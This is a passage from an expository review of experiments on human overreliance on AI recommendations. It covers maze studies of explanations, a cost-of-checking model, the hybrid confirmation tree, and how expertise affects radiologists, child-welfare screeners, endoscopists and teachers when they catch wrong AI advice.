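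The radiologists seem to have kept looking beyond what the model flagged. They found the same share of lesions with and without heatmaps, and the averages imply that both groups found at least two-thirds of the lesions that the model had missed.

In a session with black-box suggestions from the start, the sleep scorer with the most false positives reviewed only the suggested stretches of the recording and finished in five minutes, when the median was 18. Over that whole night, the network missed 41 of the 233 arousals in the hospital's scoring, and nobody could have found those by checking only the suggestions. Judged only by the total number of arousals marked, this scorer was still the most accurate of the eight in that condition, because the others marked too few.

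## The cost of checking, and judging before seeing the advice

A factory worker can check a coloured spot on a circuit board in seconds. Checking a verdict on a two-page CV takes almost as long as judging the CV without advice, and explanations did little to help people catch wrong verdicts. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested whether people follow wrong advice because checking it takes too much effort.

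Across five experiments, 731 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies, had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI recommended one exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed in a pilot.

### Following a line through a maze

The mazes were 10, 25 or 50 squares wide. Some participants saw only the recommended exit. Others also saw the AI's path to it, either as a line highlighted on the maze or as written directions ("left, up, right, up"). When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall. The line and the directions contained the same information, but people given the directions had to trace each step to find the wall.

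Everyone practised with feedback and then did the test without it. People with small and medium mazes solved 30 in the test, six of them with a wrong recommendation. People with large mazes solved 15, three of them with a wrong recommendation.

Each ratio in the table is the odds of following wrong advice under the first condition divided by the odds under the second. A ratio of 5 could mean that people followed 50% of wrong recommendations under the first condition and 17% under the second. The ratios are correct only if the paper reports its effects as log odds, which the size of the effects suggests.

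| Conditions compared | Mazes | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit only / highlighted line | Small | 1.2 | 0.2 to 8.8 |
| Exit only / highlighted line | Medium | 2.5 | 0.7 to 8.0 |
| Exit only / highlighted line | Large | 5.7 | 2.4 to 15.8 |
| Written directions / highlighted line | Medium | 5.1 | 1.7 to 16.1 |
| Written directions / highlighted line | Large | 5.1 | 2.0 to 13.1 |
| Bonus of $0.01 / bonus of $0.50 | Large | 2.5 | 1.5 to 4.3 |

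The highlighted line clearly reduced overreliance in large mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that it made no difference in small ones, which people could easily solve alone. Their data are too imprecise to show this, because the interval for small mazes includes the effect they found in large ones.

The written directions did not reduce overreliance at any maze size, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023). This is the most important result for transparent models, because people with directions could see the AI's complete path and could have tested every step. Seeing it didn't help when checking it took about as much effort as solving the maze. However, the researchers recruited the directions group after the others, so they did not randomly assign people to directions or lines.

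In the bonus experiment, 114 participants each solved half their mazes for $0.01 per correct answer and half for $0.50. The larger bonus reduced overreliance, but the highlighted line had a bigger effect in the same experiment, with a ratio of about 12.

In a small exploratory experiment, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong recommendation. But an AI that could detect when its path crossed a wall could have corrected the path. The blue line is therefore more like the message that pointed out unusual apartments than an explanation from a model that hasn't detected its error.

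The last experiment measured how much 76 people valued seeing the path to a maze's recommended exit. They could solve a maze with only the recommended exit for 100 credits, or accept fewer credits to see the path as well. On average, they gave up about 19 more credits (just under two cents) for a highlighted line than for written directions.

Before using mazes, the researchers preregistered two similar studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages with the relevant words highlighted. They stopped both early because there did not appear to be a large effect. Their explanation is that people could skim even the longest passages, so the highlights saved little effort. The explanation fits their theory, but they came up with it after seeing the results.

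### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain overreliance as a choice between strategies. A person can accept the recommendation, which takes almost no effort, or she can engage with the task by checking the answer or solving the problem alone. She weighs the costs and benefits, perhaps subconsciously, and chooses the strategy that seems most worthwhile. Their account can be simplified to an inequality. She checks when

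p × L × q > C

Here p is her estimate of the chance that the recommendation is wrong, L is the loss she avoids by catching an error, q is the chance that checking finds the error, and C is the cost of checking, in the same units as L. In the experiments, larger mazes raised C, the highlighted line lowered it, and the bonus raised L.

Suppose the loan officer's time costs €1 a minute and wrongly refusing a loan costs the bank €400 in lost profit. She believes 5% of the model's refusals are wrong. With a black box, she has to reassess the application from scratch, which takes 20 minutes and finds 80% of errors. The expected gain is 0.05 × €400 × 0.8 = €16, which is less than the €20 cost of checking, so she doesn't check.

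The bank then shows her the rule behind each refusal, and checking now takes six minutes. If nothing else changes, she checks, because the expected gain is still €16 and checking costs only €6. But the rule might also look so sensible that she believes only 1% of refusals are wrong. The expected gain is then €3.20, which is less than the €6 cost, so she again doesn't check.

| What the officer sees | p | L | q | Expected gain | C | Does she check? |
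|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 5% | €400 | 80% | €16.00 | €20 | No |
| Recommendation and rule | 5% | €400 | 80% | €16.00 | €6 | Yes |
| Recommendation and a rule that reassures her | 1% | €400 | 80% | €3.20 | €6 | No |

If 5% of refusals are still wrong, her new confidence costs the bank an average of €10 per refusal, because she skips a €6 check that is worth €16. Under the rule, she checks only if she still believes that at least 1.9% of refusals are wrong.

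The example also assumes that reading the rule finds as many errors as a full reassessment. If most errors come from mistyped incomes, q could fall to 25%. The expected gain would then be €5, and she would be right not to read the rule.

Hunsicker and colleagues' hiring experiment suggests that explanations can reassure people in this way, since participants who saw bars stayed closer to wrong scores. There was no sign of this in the mazes, where people with written directions followed wrong advice about as often as people who saw only the exit. Practising with feedback may have given the maze participants a realistic idea of how often the AI was wrong.

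Money alone can't explain what participants did. The study paid $4 for 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute. With a 20% chance of error and a bonus of one cent, a perfect check would earn 0.2 cents on average, less than the pay for one second of work. Yet people caught mistakes in the experiments without a bonus. Some said they enjoyed the mazes, and others may have wanted to be right. The inequality also leaves out false alarms. An officer who checks a correct refusal may wrongly reverse it, which reduces the value of checking.

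Colleagues' behaviour may also affect whether people check. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) describes a simulation in which people learn from their peers. Making checks easier did not reduce the losses from poor decisions, but making other people's checks highly visible led almost everyone to check. The simulation greatly simplifies checking, and nobody has yet fitted it to data from real workplaces.

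### Explanations that let people verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help a person verify the answer, and that it matters less whether they accurately describe the model. For example, a highlighted path through a maze would prove that the exit is reachable even if the AI had found the exit some other way. The weights of a large linear model describe exactly how it reached its answer, but nobody can feasibly use them to verify that the answer is right.

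Their standard is *complementary performance*, meaning that a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. They list 29 comparisons from earlier studies, including the apartment experiments. In five of these, explanations let people verify the AI's recommendation, and all five achieved complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 achieved it, and in those three, people did just as well with the AI's recommendation and confidence score as with an explanation.

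This pattern is less convincing than it looks, because Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. Complementary performance is also a demanding test. If the AI is much more accurate than the person, an explanation could raise the hit rate substantially without producing complementary performance.

Whether people can verify an answer depends on the question as well as the explanation. Suppose a maze has three reachable exits and the task is to find the nearest one. A line to the recommended exit shows only that the exit is reachable. Fok and Weld predict that this line would not help people, but that showing the shortest path to each of the three exits would. Even when the task is just to find a reachable exit, a line that crosses a wall shows only that this path is wrong. The person still has to solve the maze to find the right exit, which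 takes much more work than detecting the error.

A loan decision is harder to verify than a maze. The officer can confirm that an applicant started her job three months ago, but nothing in the file proves whether she will repay. Fok and Weld accept that explanations can reveal a fatal flaw, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. They think this rarely helps, partly because models often make mistakes for plausible reasons and partly because an answer can be right despite flawed reasoning, as in the bird example.

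They also object to calling every acceptance of a wrong answer inappropriate. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time. If she is unsure and follows the AI, her choice is sensible even if the AI's answer turns out to be wrong. In the inequality, p is so small that checking would rarely be worth the effort.

In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when an explanation doesn't prove the answer. In June 2023, 200 people read short biographies and chose each person's profession from a list of five, such as surgeon or physician. Everyone saw an AI's answer, and 97 of them also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced it. The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed without advice.

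The highlights reduced overreliance for easy biographies, but the benefit disappeared as the biographies became harder. For the hardest, the highlights may have increased overreliance. This looks like the opposite of the maze result because difficulty means different things in the two studies. A large maze takes a long time to solve, but it has one clear answer, and a line makes that answer quick to check. A hard biography is no longer than an easy one, but it is more ambiguous. If it could describe either a surgeon or a physician, highlighting "patients" and "hospital" doesn't show which.

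An explanation can help even if it verifies only part of an answer. Fok and Weld suggest that highlighting 90% of a maze path might save enough effort to help. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments with partial explanations, one of which asked 210 people to correct spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations worked better. For language models, *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes measuring directly whether a justification helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. It finds that making justifications better at this requires outside information suited to the subject.

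### Recording a judgment before showing the advice

An organisation can also have reviewers make their own decision before they see a recommendation, so that they can't skip the task, however long it takes. In the apartment experiments, the researchers had attributed the harm from seeing the model's weights to information overload, and that harm disappeared when participants priced every apartment first.

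The *hybrid confirmation tree* goes further and never shows people the AI's advice. A person and an AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer is final; otherwise, a second person breaks the tie.

Suppose a loan officer, her colleague and a model are each right about 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. For every 100 applications, the officer and the model agree on 64 right answers and 4 wrong ones. They disagree on the other 32, and the colleague settles 25.6 of these correctly. Together they make 89.6 right decisions, compared with 80 for any of them alone, but this takes 132 human judgments instead of 100. Nobody rechecks the 4 applications that both the officer and the model got wrong. There would probably be more of these in practice, because the same cases are often hard for both people and models.

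In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared this procedure with giving people advice. They simulated the procedure using ten existing datasets, with 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people on subjects including skin cancer, colonoscopies, deepfakes, news headlines and rearrests. For each pair of people who had judged the same case without advice, they calculated what would have happened if one had been the first judge and the other the tiebreaker.

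The tree was more accurate than people who received advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 points overall. A related paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), found that it was up to 10 points more accurate than a majority vote among people, with 28% to 44% fewer human decisions.

Berger and colleagues also compared the tree with what they call explained advice. The tree did better in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equally well in two and worse in three. This is weaker evidence for the tree than the counts suggest. In three of the wins, people saw an explanation but no recommendation, and in one of the losses they saw a recommendation with the AI's accuracy but no explanation. The tree won eight of the other 12 comparisons, which did use explained recommendations. Only one of those eight wins, on skin cancer, had a 95% interval that excluded zero, and the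 tree's advantage there was about 3 points. All three losses came from a task of spotting fake hotel reviews, which people did barely better than chance (51.1%), so the tiebreakers were of little use.

The tree's advantage does not come from catching more of the AI's mistakes. The table shows how tiebreakers and people with advice settled disagreements between a person's own judgment and the AI's.

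| | People with advice | Tiebreakers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 80% | 47% |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 66% | 29% |
| d′ | 0.43 | 0.48 |

People with advice mostly stuck to their own answer, whether or not the AI was right. In six of the ten datasets they had judged the same cases earlier without advice, so having people judge first does not by itself make them good at using the advice afterwards. Tiebreakers, who had given no earlier answer, sided with the AI more often, but their d′ was about the same, so they were hardly better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

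Siding with the AI helped because the AI was right in most disagreements. Out of every 100 cases, it was right in about 21 disagreements and wrong in 13. Based on these averages, tiebreakers settled about 21 of the 34 correctly, compared with 17 or 18 for people with advice. Always following the AI would also have settled about 21 correctly, so on average the tree may be no more accurate than the AI alone. But the tree still requires at least one person to approve every decision.

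When the AI was wrong, the tree was 12 points less accurate than people with advice and 17 points less accurate than people working alone. An organisation that employs reviewers mainly to catch the AI's rare but serious mistakes could therefore be worse off using the tree, even if overall accuracy improved.

The tree also takes more work. The first person has to judge every case without help, and a second person had to act as tiebreaker in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Berger and colleagues suggest reserving the most skilled people for the tiebreaker role. When the tiebreaker came from the most accurate third of participants, the tree did 5.6 to 17 points better than advice, depending on the first person's accuracy. When the tiebreaker came from the least accurate third, it did 1 to 3.3 points worse than advice.

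## Does domain expertise help? Radiologists, child-welfare screeners and clinicians

In Berger and colleagues' simulations, the tree outperformed advice by the widest margin when the tiebreaker was one of the most accurate people. This may be a reason to have experts review a model's recommendations, although a person can be good at a task without being good at noticing wrong advice about it. People also use "expertise" to mean different things. A loan officer with twenty years in lending has domain expertise, and a course on regression would give her knowledge of machine learning. If she calls herself an expert, that is self-rated skill, which may be inaccurate.

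### Radiologists who received wrong advice

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared 138 radiologists with 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight patients using an X-ray, a short description of the patient and a piece of advice, which was wrong for two of the eight. Human experts wrote all the advice, but some participants were told it came from an AI system.

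Among the radiologists, 28% made the right diagnosis both times the advice was wrong, and another 28% were wrong both times. Among the other physicians, 17% were right both times and 42% were wrong both times. The rest of each group was right once, so average accuracy when the advice was wrong was about 50% for the radiologists and 38% for the others.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, May 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists sorted mammograms into BI-RADS categories, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the radiological society that published the study, 11 of the radiologists were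 inexperienced, 11 were moderately experienced, and five were very experienced, averaging more than 15 years of practice.

| Readers | Right after wrong advice | Wrong after correct advice | d′ (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, other physicians | 38% | 25% | 0.4 |
| Chest X-rays, radiologists | 50% | 10% | 1.3 |
| Mammograms, inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% | 0.0 |
| Mammograms, moderately experienced | 24.8% | 18.7% | 0.2 |
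| Mammograms, very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% | 0.8 |

The middle column of percentages is a false-alarm rate, because anyone who gave a wrong answer after correct advice must have rejected it. The column before it is a minimum hit rate, because a reader can reject a wrong suggestion and still choose another wrong answer. The d′ values are therefore rough minimums, calculated from group averages.

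Domain expertise helped in both experiments. Experienced readers answered correctly more often when the advice was wrong, without rejecting more of the correct advice, so they were better at telling the two apart and not just more suspicious. Even so, the very experienced mammogram readers gave the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Neither experiment tested readers without advice, so it is unclear how many of these errors the suggestions caused.

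The radiologists rated advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI system, but their diagnoses were about equally accurate whichever label they saw. Nothing else Gaube and colleagues measured, including years of experience, predicted which physicians would follow wrong advice, although more experienced radiologists were more accurate overall.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) supplies the missing baseline, because its nine readers examined scans both with and without AI. They looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, in 20 brain scans. In some scans the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers called 63% of these falsely marked scans unremarkable when they worked alone, but only 23% when they saw the AI's mark. For moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60% to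 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%.

This suggests that enough experience can cancel the effect of a false alarm. But each percentage comes from only 30 ratings, apparently by three readers. Readers could also see from the mark where to look, so an expert might do worse when the AI has missed an aneurysm.

### A fault in a child-welfare risk score

None of these readers' answers affected a patient. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied real decisions by call screeners at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The screeners decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. From August 2016, a model gave them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. If the model predicted a high enough risk that a child would be placed outside the home, the call was also labelled "mandatory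 screen-in", and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

Some of the scores were wrong because of a software fault. When the model requested a family's records, the database sometimes returned zeros, so a family with earlier child-welfare cases could look like one without any. The fault created a natural experiment, since researchers could not ethically have introduced such errors into real child-protection work. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores for calls up to December 2017 and found that most were the same as, or close to, the scores screeners had seen.

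Screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the correct score was higher, compared with around 30% of the others. They also sent 66% of all calls labelled mandatory for investigation, but only 57% of those that should not have had the label. The outcomes were consistent with the screeners' judgment. When they sent a call with a displayed score of 11 to 15 for investigation and the correct score was higher, the agency opened a case for the family more than half the time, compared with 15% of the time for other calls in that range.

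The screeners saw no explanation of the score and none of its inputs. But they had heard the call, and they could look up the family's records, which still showed the earlier cases that the model had counted as zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the records without it.

As with the glucose reading spoiled by fruit juice, the input was wrong, and the screeners could check it another way. They needed to know about families and records but not how the model worked. A screener who found three earlier investigations in the file had good reason to disregard a low score, even if she didn't know why it was low.

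This is case-level detection, in the terms used for the apartment experiments. The screeners responded differently to wrong scores, but there is no sign that they worked out what was wrong with the model. Some may not have thought the score was mistaken, and may just have given more weight to what they had read and heard. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that screeners might have found the fault if the tool had displayed the facts it used, but that this might also have discouraged them from looking at the original records, making them more likely to miss children at risk.

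The screeners corrected scores that were too low much more than scores that were too high. When scores were too high, the screeners made a clear difference only at the top of the scale. Among calls whose correct score made investigation mandatory, the investigation rate was about the same whatever score the screeners saw, as if the score had no influence. Yet the rate for calls of this kind had risen from 58% to 71% when the county introduced the tool. Perhaps the tool prompted screeners to study the records more closely, or perhaps the calls with wrong scores differed in some other way. It is hard to tell because the errors were not randomly assigned.

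### Correcting labels and overlooking the rest

In Levy, Agrawal and colleagues' *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), people with medical training caught most of the software's wrong suggestions but overlooked more of what it had left out. The 18 participants had completed at least two years of medical school, and four had graduated. They had to find every medical term in a set of doctors' notes and link it to the right entry in a vocabulary of more than 400,000. The abbreviation "MS", for example, can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis, mental status or medical student.

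In one part of the study, most participants received notes in which the software had already marked and labelled the easier terms. They accepted more than 99% of the suggestions that were entirely correct. When the software had marked a real term but given it the wrong label, the typical participant accepted only 17% of the labels unchanged. Treating these as a hit rate of 83% and a false-alarm rate of 1% gives a d′ above 3, far higher than for the mammograms. The labels were easy to check because the phrase and the label were both on the screen. Flags showing the software's confidence made no noticeable difference.

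Participants who received suggestions found 58% of the terms the software hadn't marked, compared with 74% for those who received none. Both groups had done the task earlier without pre-marked terms. Compared with that round, the share they found fell by an average of 12 points among people with suggestions and rose by an average of 4 points among people without. Participants didn't notice this, and in the exit survey they said the suggestions had made the remaining terms easier to find. A hit rate doesn't measure this problem because it counts only the recommendations a model makes.

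In the earlier part, participants had marked the terms themselves, and some saw a list of ten possible labels for each. They learned where the software was usually weak, which helped them find its usual mistakes but left them more exposed to unusual ones. They searched the full vocabulary only 17% of the time when the list contained a right answer, but more than 80% of the time when the term was of a kind the software handled badly. For one group, Levy and colleagues also removed the right answer from some lists that would normally have included it. This group searched for 73% of those terms and labelled only 53% correctly, compared with 76% in the other groups.

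Participants' earlier accuracy at the task didn't predict how often they accepted wrong suggested labels, although with 18 people a moderate relationship could have gone unnoticed. One person who had been below average accepted only 8% of the wrong labels, while another who had been above average accepted 58%.

### Endoscopists who overruled correct advice

In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) found that experts who often overrule a model can seem more careful than they are. They asked 22 endoscopists, four of them experts, to look for early cancer or its precursors in 96 videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Some judged each video first alone and then with an AI system that marked suspicious areas.

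The study reports that experts were significantly more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first judgment even when the AI was also correct (p = 0.042). The published counts can be used to check this result and to calculate how often each group caught the AI's mistakes.

| | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Right first answer, before seeing the AI | 201 of 282 (71%) | 509 of 752 (68%) |
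| Right final answer when the AI was wrong | 14 of 42 (33%) | 41 of 112 (37%) |
| Wrong final answer when the AI was correct | 46 of 240 (19%) | 119 of 640 (19%) |
| Gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong | 5 of 18 (28%) | 15 of 52 (29%) |
| Gave up a right answer when the AI was correct | 5 of 183 (2.7%) | 6 of 457 (1.3%) |
| Kept a wrong answer when the AI was correct | 41 of 57 (72%) | 113 of 183 (62%) |

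The experts were no better than the non-experts at rejecting the AI's mistakes, and they made new errors by following it about as often. They also overrode correct output, and counting overrides alone would make these errors look like independent judgment. When asked afterwards why they had disregarded the AI, endoscopists often could say only that it "did not feel right".

The difference that Roser and colleagues emphasise is less certain than its p-value of 0.042 suggests. It rests on five cases among experts and six among non-experts. The p-value matches a comparison of only the answers that people changed when the AI was correct. In that comparison, 5 of the experts' 21 changes were for the worse, as were 6 of the non-experts' 76. If the comparison includes every correct first answer that people could have abandoned, as in the table, the difference could easily be chance (p is about 0.2).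 The totals would also fit just three experts and eight non-experts.

The experts' first answers were only slightly more accurate than the non-experts', so this was a weak test of domain expertise. But the experts were consistently more confident, whether or not the AI was correct. Roser and colleagues suggest that this confidence may have led experts to rely on their own judgment.

Conversely, doctors can read an image correctly and still follow a wrong AI estimate. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation, radiology trainees chose a BI-RADS category and then a plan for the patient, sometimes with a wrong AI risk estimate. In 19.4% of the cases where they chose the right category despite the wrong estimate, they still changed the plan to follow it, though their own reading should have made them doubt the AI. An experimenter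 who recorded only the plans would have concluded that they had misread the image.

### Mathematics, machine learning and self-rated skill

Someone who knows little about a task might still catch a model's mistakes by understanding how models fail. The 2020 experiment *Misplaced Trust* is a good test of this. It sorted 175 adults into five groups by their knowledge of mathematics and machine learning, and asked them which of two similar animals was in a photo or which of two photos showed more people. The groups did about equally well without recommendations, so a difference in how they handled wrong advice would not simply reflect skill at the task.

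Participants could sometimes watch short videos about the model's training data, design and accuracy, and about the numbers behind the displayed recommendation. These numbers gave reason to doubt some of the wrong recommendations. For example, the model might have given two animals tiny and almost equal probabilities, so it had hardly any basis for choosing between them.

People who were good at mathematics tended to reject more of these doubtful recommendations if they had watched the video with the numbers, while people who were weak at mathematics tended to reject fewer. The numbers seemed to make the first group more wary and to reassure the second. But the pattern differed between the two tasks, and only two of the ten comparisons were significant, one in each direction. Some participants had also chosen whether to watch the video, so those who did may have differed from those who didn't.

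Skill in mathematics seemed to matter at least as much as knowledge of machine learning. Among people with a middling knowledge of machine learning, those who were better at mathematics did better on wrong recommendations when they had to watch the videos (p = 0.0096). Among people equally good at mathematics, those with little knowledge of machine learning and those with middling knowledge did not differ significantly. A person can see that 2% against 1.9% is a weak reason to prefer one answer without knowing how a neural network learns.

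Participants judged their knowledge of machine learning poorly. People who scored low on the knowledge test rated themselves almost evenly across a five-point scale from "no knowledge" to "expert". More people called themselves experts in this group than in the middle or high group, though it was also by far the largest, with 92 people. This is a reason for caution about the antidepressant experiment, which measured clinicians' familiarity with machine learning only by self-rating.

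*I Can Do Better Than Your AI* (Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues, 2019) measured both knowledge and self-rated familiarity. The 529 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, played a game in which three diners repeatedly order either a cheap hot dog or an expensive lobster and split the bill. Ordering lobster gives a diner a better result in any single round, but the other diners may respond by ordering it too. An adviser called the Dining Guru recommended an order in each round. Before the game, participants rated their familiarity with games of this kind and, after some training, took an 11-question test on the rules and strategy.

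People who claimed more familiarity scored lower on the test (a correlation of −0.30) and played slightly worse. They also followed the adviser less, even though they said they trusted it more. Schaffer and colleagues attribute this mainly to overconfidence. Inattention could also explain it, since people who agree with every questionnaire statement will claim both familiarity and trust, and will probably do badly on a test. The researchers removed participants whose answers showed an obvious pattern, such as the same rating for every question, but kept others who may not have been paying attention.

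For half the participants, the adviser also displayed a bar chart of the points it predicted for each order. The chart raised the share of rounds in which people followed the advice from about 30% to 40% among those who reported the least familiarity, and had no significant effect on anyone else. Among those who reported the most familiarity, people who saw the chart knew less about what was happening in the game when the researchers paused it to ask. The chart might have distracted them from the game, as the visible weights may have distracted people from the odd layout of an apartment.

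The researchers had some advisers make errors, but they report how often people followed the advice overall, not how often they rejected wrong advice. Following the advice less was not a sign of good judgment in this game, because participants chose the best order in 59% of rounds and even the most error-prone adviser would have done so in 60%.

### Whether transparency helps experts more than novices

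Domain expertise could make transparency more or less helpful. A doctor is better able than a novice to spot the wrong threshold in the diabetes app's rule, so seeing the rule should help her more. But she might have rejected the app's advice even without seeing the rule, in which case a novice who receives the rule with a short note on normal levels has more to gain.

Suppose an experiment that varied both expertise and transparency produced these hit rates, with the same false-alarm rate in every group:

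| | Black box | Transparent model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 60% | 75% | 15 points |
| Novices | 40% | 45% | 5 points |

The result of interest is the *interaction*, the difference between the two gains, which is 10 points here. Interactions are hard to measure because each gain is uncertain, and the uncertainties add up. With equal groups, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of transparency's average effect. Researchers therefore need four times as many participants to estimate the interaction as precisely as the average effect, and that many radiologists are rarely available.

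*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest comparison of experts and non-experts with and without an explanation. In the study, 222 radiologists and other physicians received diagnostic advice, sometimes with a mark on the X-ray showing where the problem was. The marks raised the other physicians' accuracy by 5.7 percentage points (p = 0.042) and the radiologists' by 3.4 (p = 0.12).

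This doesn't show that the marks helped non-experts more. The gains differ by just over 2 points, and the p-values imply a standard error of about 3.5 points for that difference, so it could easily be due to chance. More importantly for error detection, all the advice was correct, so a physician who accepted every diagnosis without looking at the X-ray would have had a perfect score. The marks may have helped physicians confirm the diagnosis, or only made them more willing to agree, which would have been harmful if some of the advice had been wrong.

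*The Role of Domain Expertise in Trusting and Following Explainable AI* (Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf, 2022) uses chess to study how a player's expertise affects trust in explainable AI, and how that trust affects behaviour. However, a strong player who ignores the program may be ignoring good advice, as the endoscopists did.

Schaffer and colleagues found that the effect of their bar chart depended on how familiar people said they were with the game, not on how much they knew about it. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a 2023 pilot study of mammography, varied explanations but adjusted for the readers' experience instead of comparing experts with novices.

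A 2026 study of lung cancer, *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, included ten specialists and ten other physicians. Each predicted whether ten real patients' cancer would be brought under control, first alone and then with a model's prediction and a post-hoc explanation of how each factor had contributed. Sensitivity, here the share of patients with a good outcome whom the physicians identified, rose by a similar amount in both groups, from 68% to 83% among specialists and from 77% to 90% among the others. But everyone who saw the prediction also saw the explanation, so the prediction alone could account for the whole improvement. The model was a logistic regression, simple enough to show in full, so the researchers could have tested a transparent model by giving some physicians its weights.

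## Teachers and physicians facing wrong recommendations: why experts miss them

Teachers routinely mark short tests, so they ought to notice when someone else has marked one wrongly. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a student exercise scored 5 out of 10. The score was always wrong. Some teachers were told that a colleague had given it, and the others that an AI grading system had.

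Each exercise had five answers, and a list showed which were correct. In the harsh version, four answers were correct, so the work deserved 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so it deserved 2. Teachers could find the fair score by counting the correct answers before they entered their own score.

The researchers measured the gap between each teacher's score and the fair one. A teacher who kept the 5 had a gap of 3 points, and one who corrected it fully had a gap of 0. The table gives the average gaps.

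| | Colleague's score | AI's score |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers corrected overly harsh scores less when they thought an AI had assigned them. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, the difference was 0.30 points (95% interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22% of the gap for a colleague's score. The unadjusted averages differ by about 14%. For lenient scores, the label made no significant difference, although the interval (−0.63 to 0.41) includes effects as large as the one for harsh scores.

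The label accounts for only a small part of the gaps. Teachers corrected roughly half of a harsh error and well under half of a lenient one, regardless of who had supposedly made it. Some teachers may have left part of the error uncorrected on purpose. In their comments, they wrote that they consider illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances when grading. A teacher who gives 4 to work that deserves 2 may have counted the answers correctly and decided to be kind. The gap therefore measures how far teachers overrode the score but doesn't establish whether they detected the error.

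### Who deferred, and why strictness might look like competence

The AI label widened the gap for harsh scores by 0.46 points among teachers under 51, 0.44 among those with a master's degree or doctorate, and 0.49 among those who rated their technological literacy highly. The effect was small and not significant among older teachers, those without a postgraduate degree and those with lower self-ratings. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons because some of the intervals overlap. Teachers also rated their technological literacy on a scale from −5 to 5, and the median was 4, so many in the lower group may have felt quite capable too.

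Monash University's press statement about the experiment, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, says younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. The published estimates don't establish this, because each compares responses to the AI label and the colleague label within a single group of teachers. Younger teachers could defer more to an AI than to a colleague and still correct the AI's scores more than older teachers do.

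After grading, teachers rated whoever had given the original score on five qualities, including ability and responsibility. Goulas and colleagues propose that a strict score looks like the work of a competent grader, so that teachers who see a harsh AI score think better of the AI and leave more of the score alone. In their statistical analysis, perceived ability accounts for 73% of the label's effect on harsh scores and perceived responsibility for 47%. (The shares add up to more than 100% because the researchers calculated each one separately and the two qualities overlap.)

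This account conflicts with another of the paper's results. Teachers rated the AI's ability lower than a colleague's even when the score was harsh, though by a smaller margin than when it was lenient. They can't have deferred to the AI more because they thought it more able if they actually thought it less able. Teachers also gave these ratings after grading, so a teacher who had left the 5 in place may have rated the grader as competent to justify her decision. Goulas and colleagues call the analysis suggestive and recommend experiments that vary the grader's record of accuracy or accountability.

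The experiment varied the label but not transparency, because nobody saw how the AI had supposedly reached its score. Still, the list of correct answers showed the error about as clearly as a rule could have. If each correct answer earns 2 points, no combination of right and wrong answers adds up to 5. A transparent grader that applied this rule could not have produced that score unless it also had another condition, which teachers could have read and questioned.

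### Disagreeing with a score without changing one's own

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured detection separately from correction. They recruited 12 people with teaching experience from universities in Taiwan to rate 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing, from 1 to 5. The raters first scored every video alone. They then saw an AI's score and its written reason for each quality, rated their agreement from 1 to 5, and could revise their own score.

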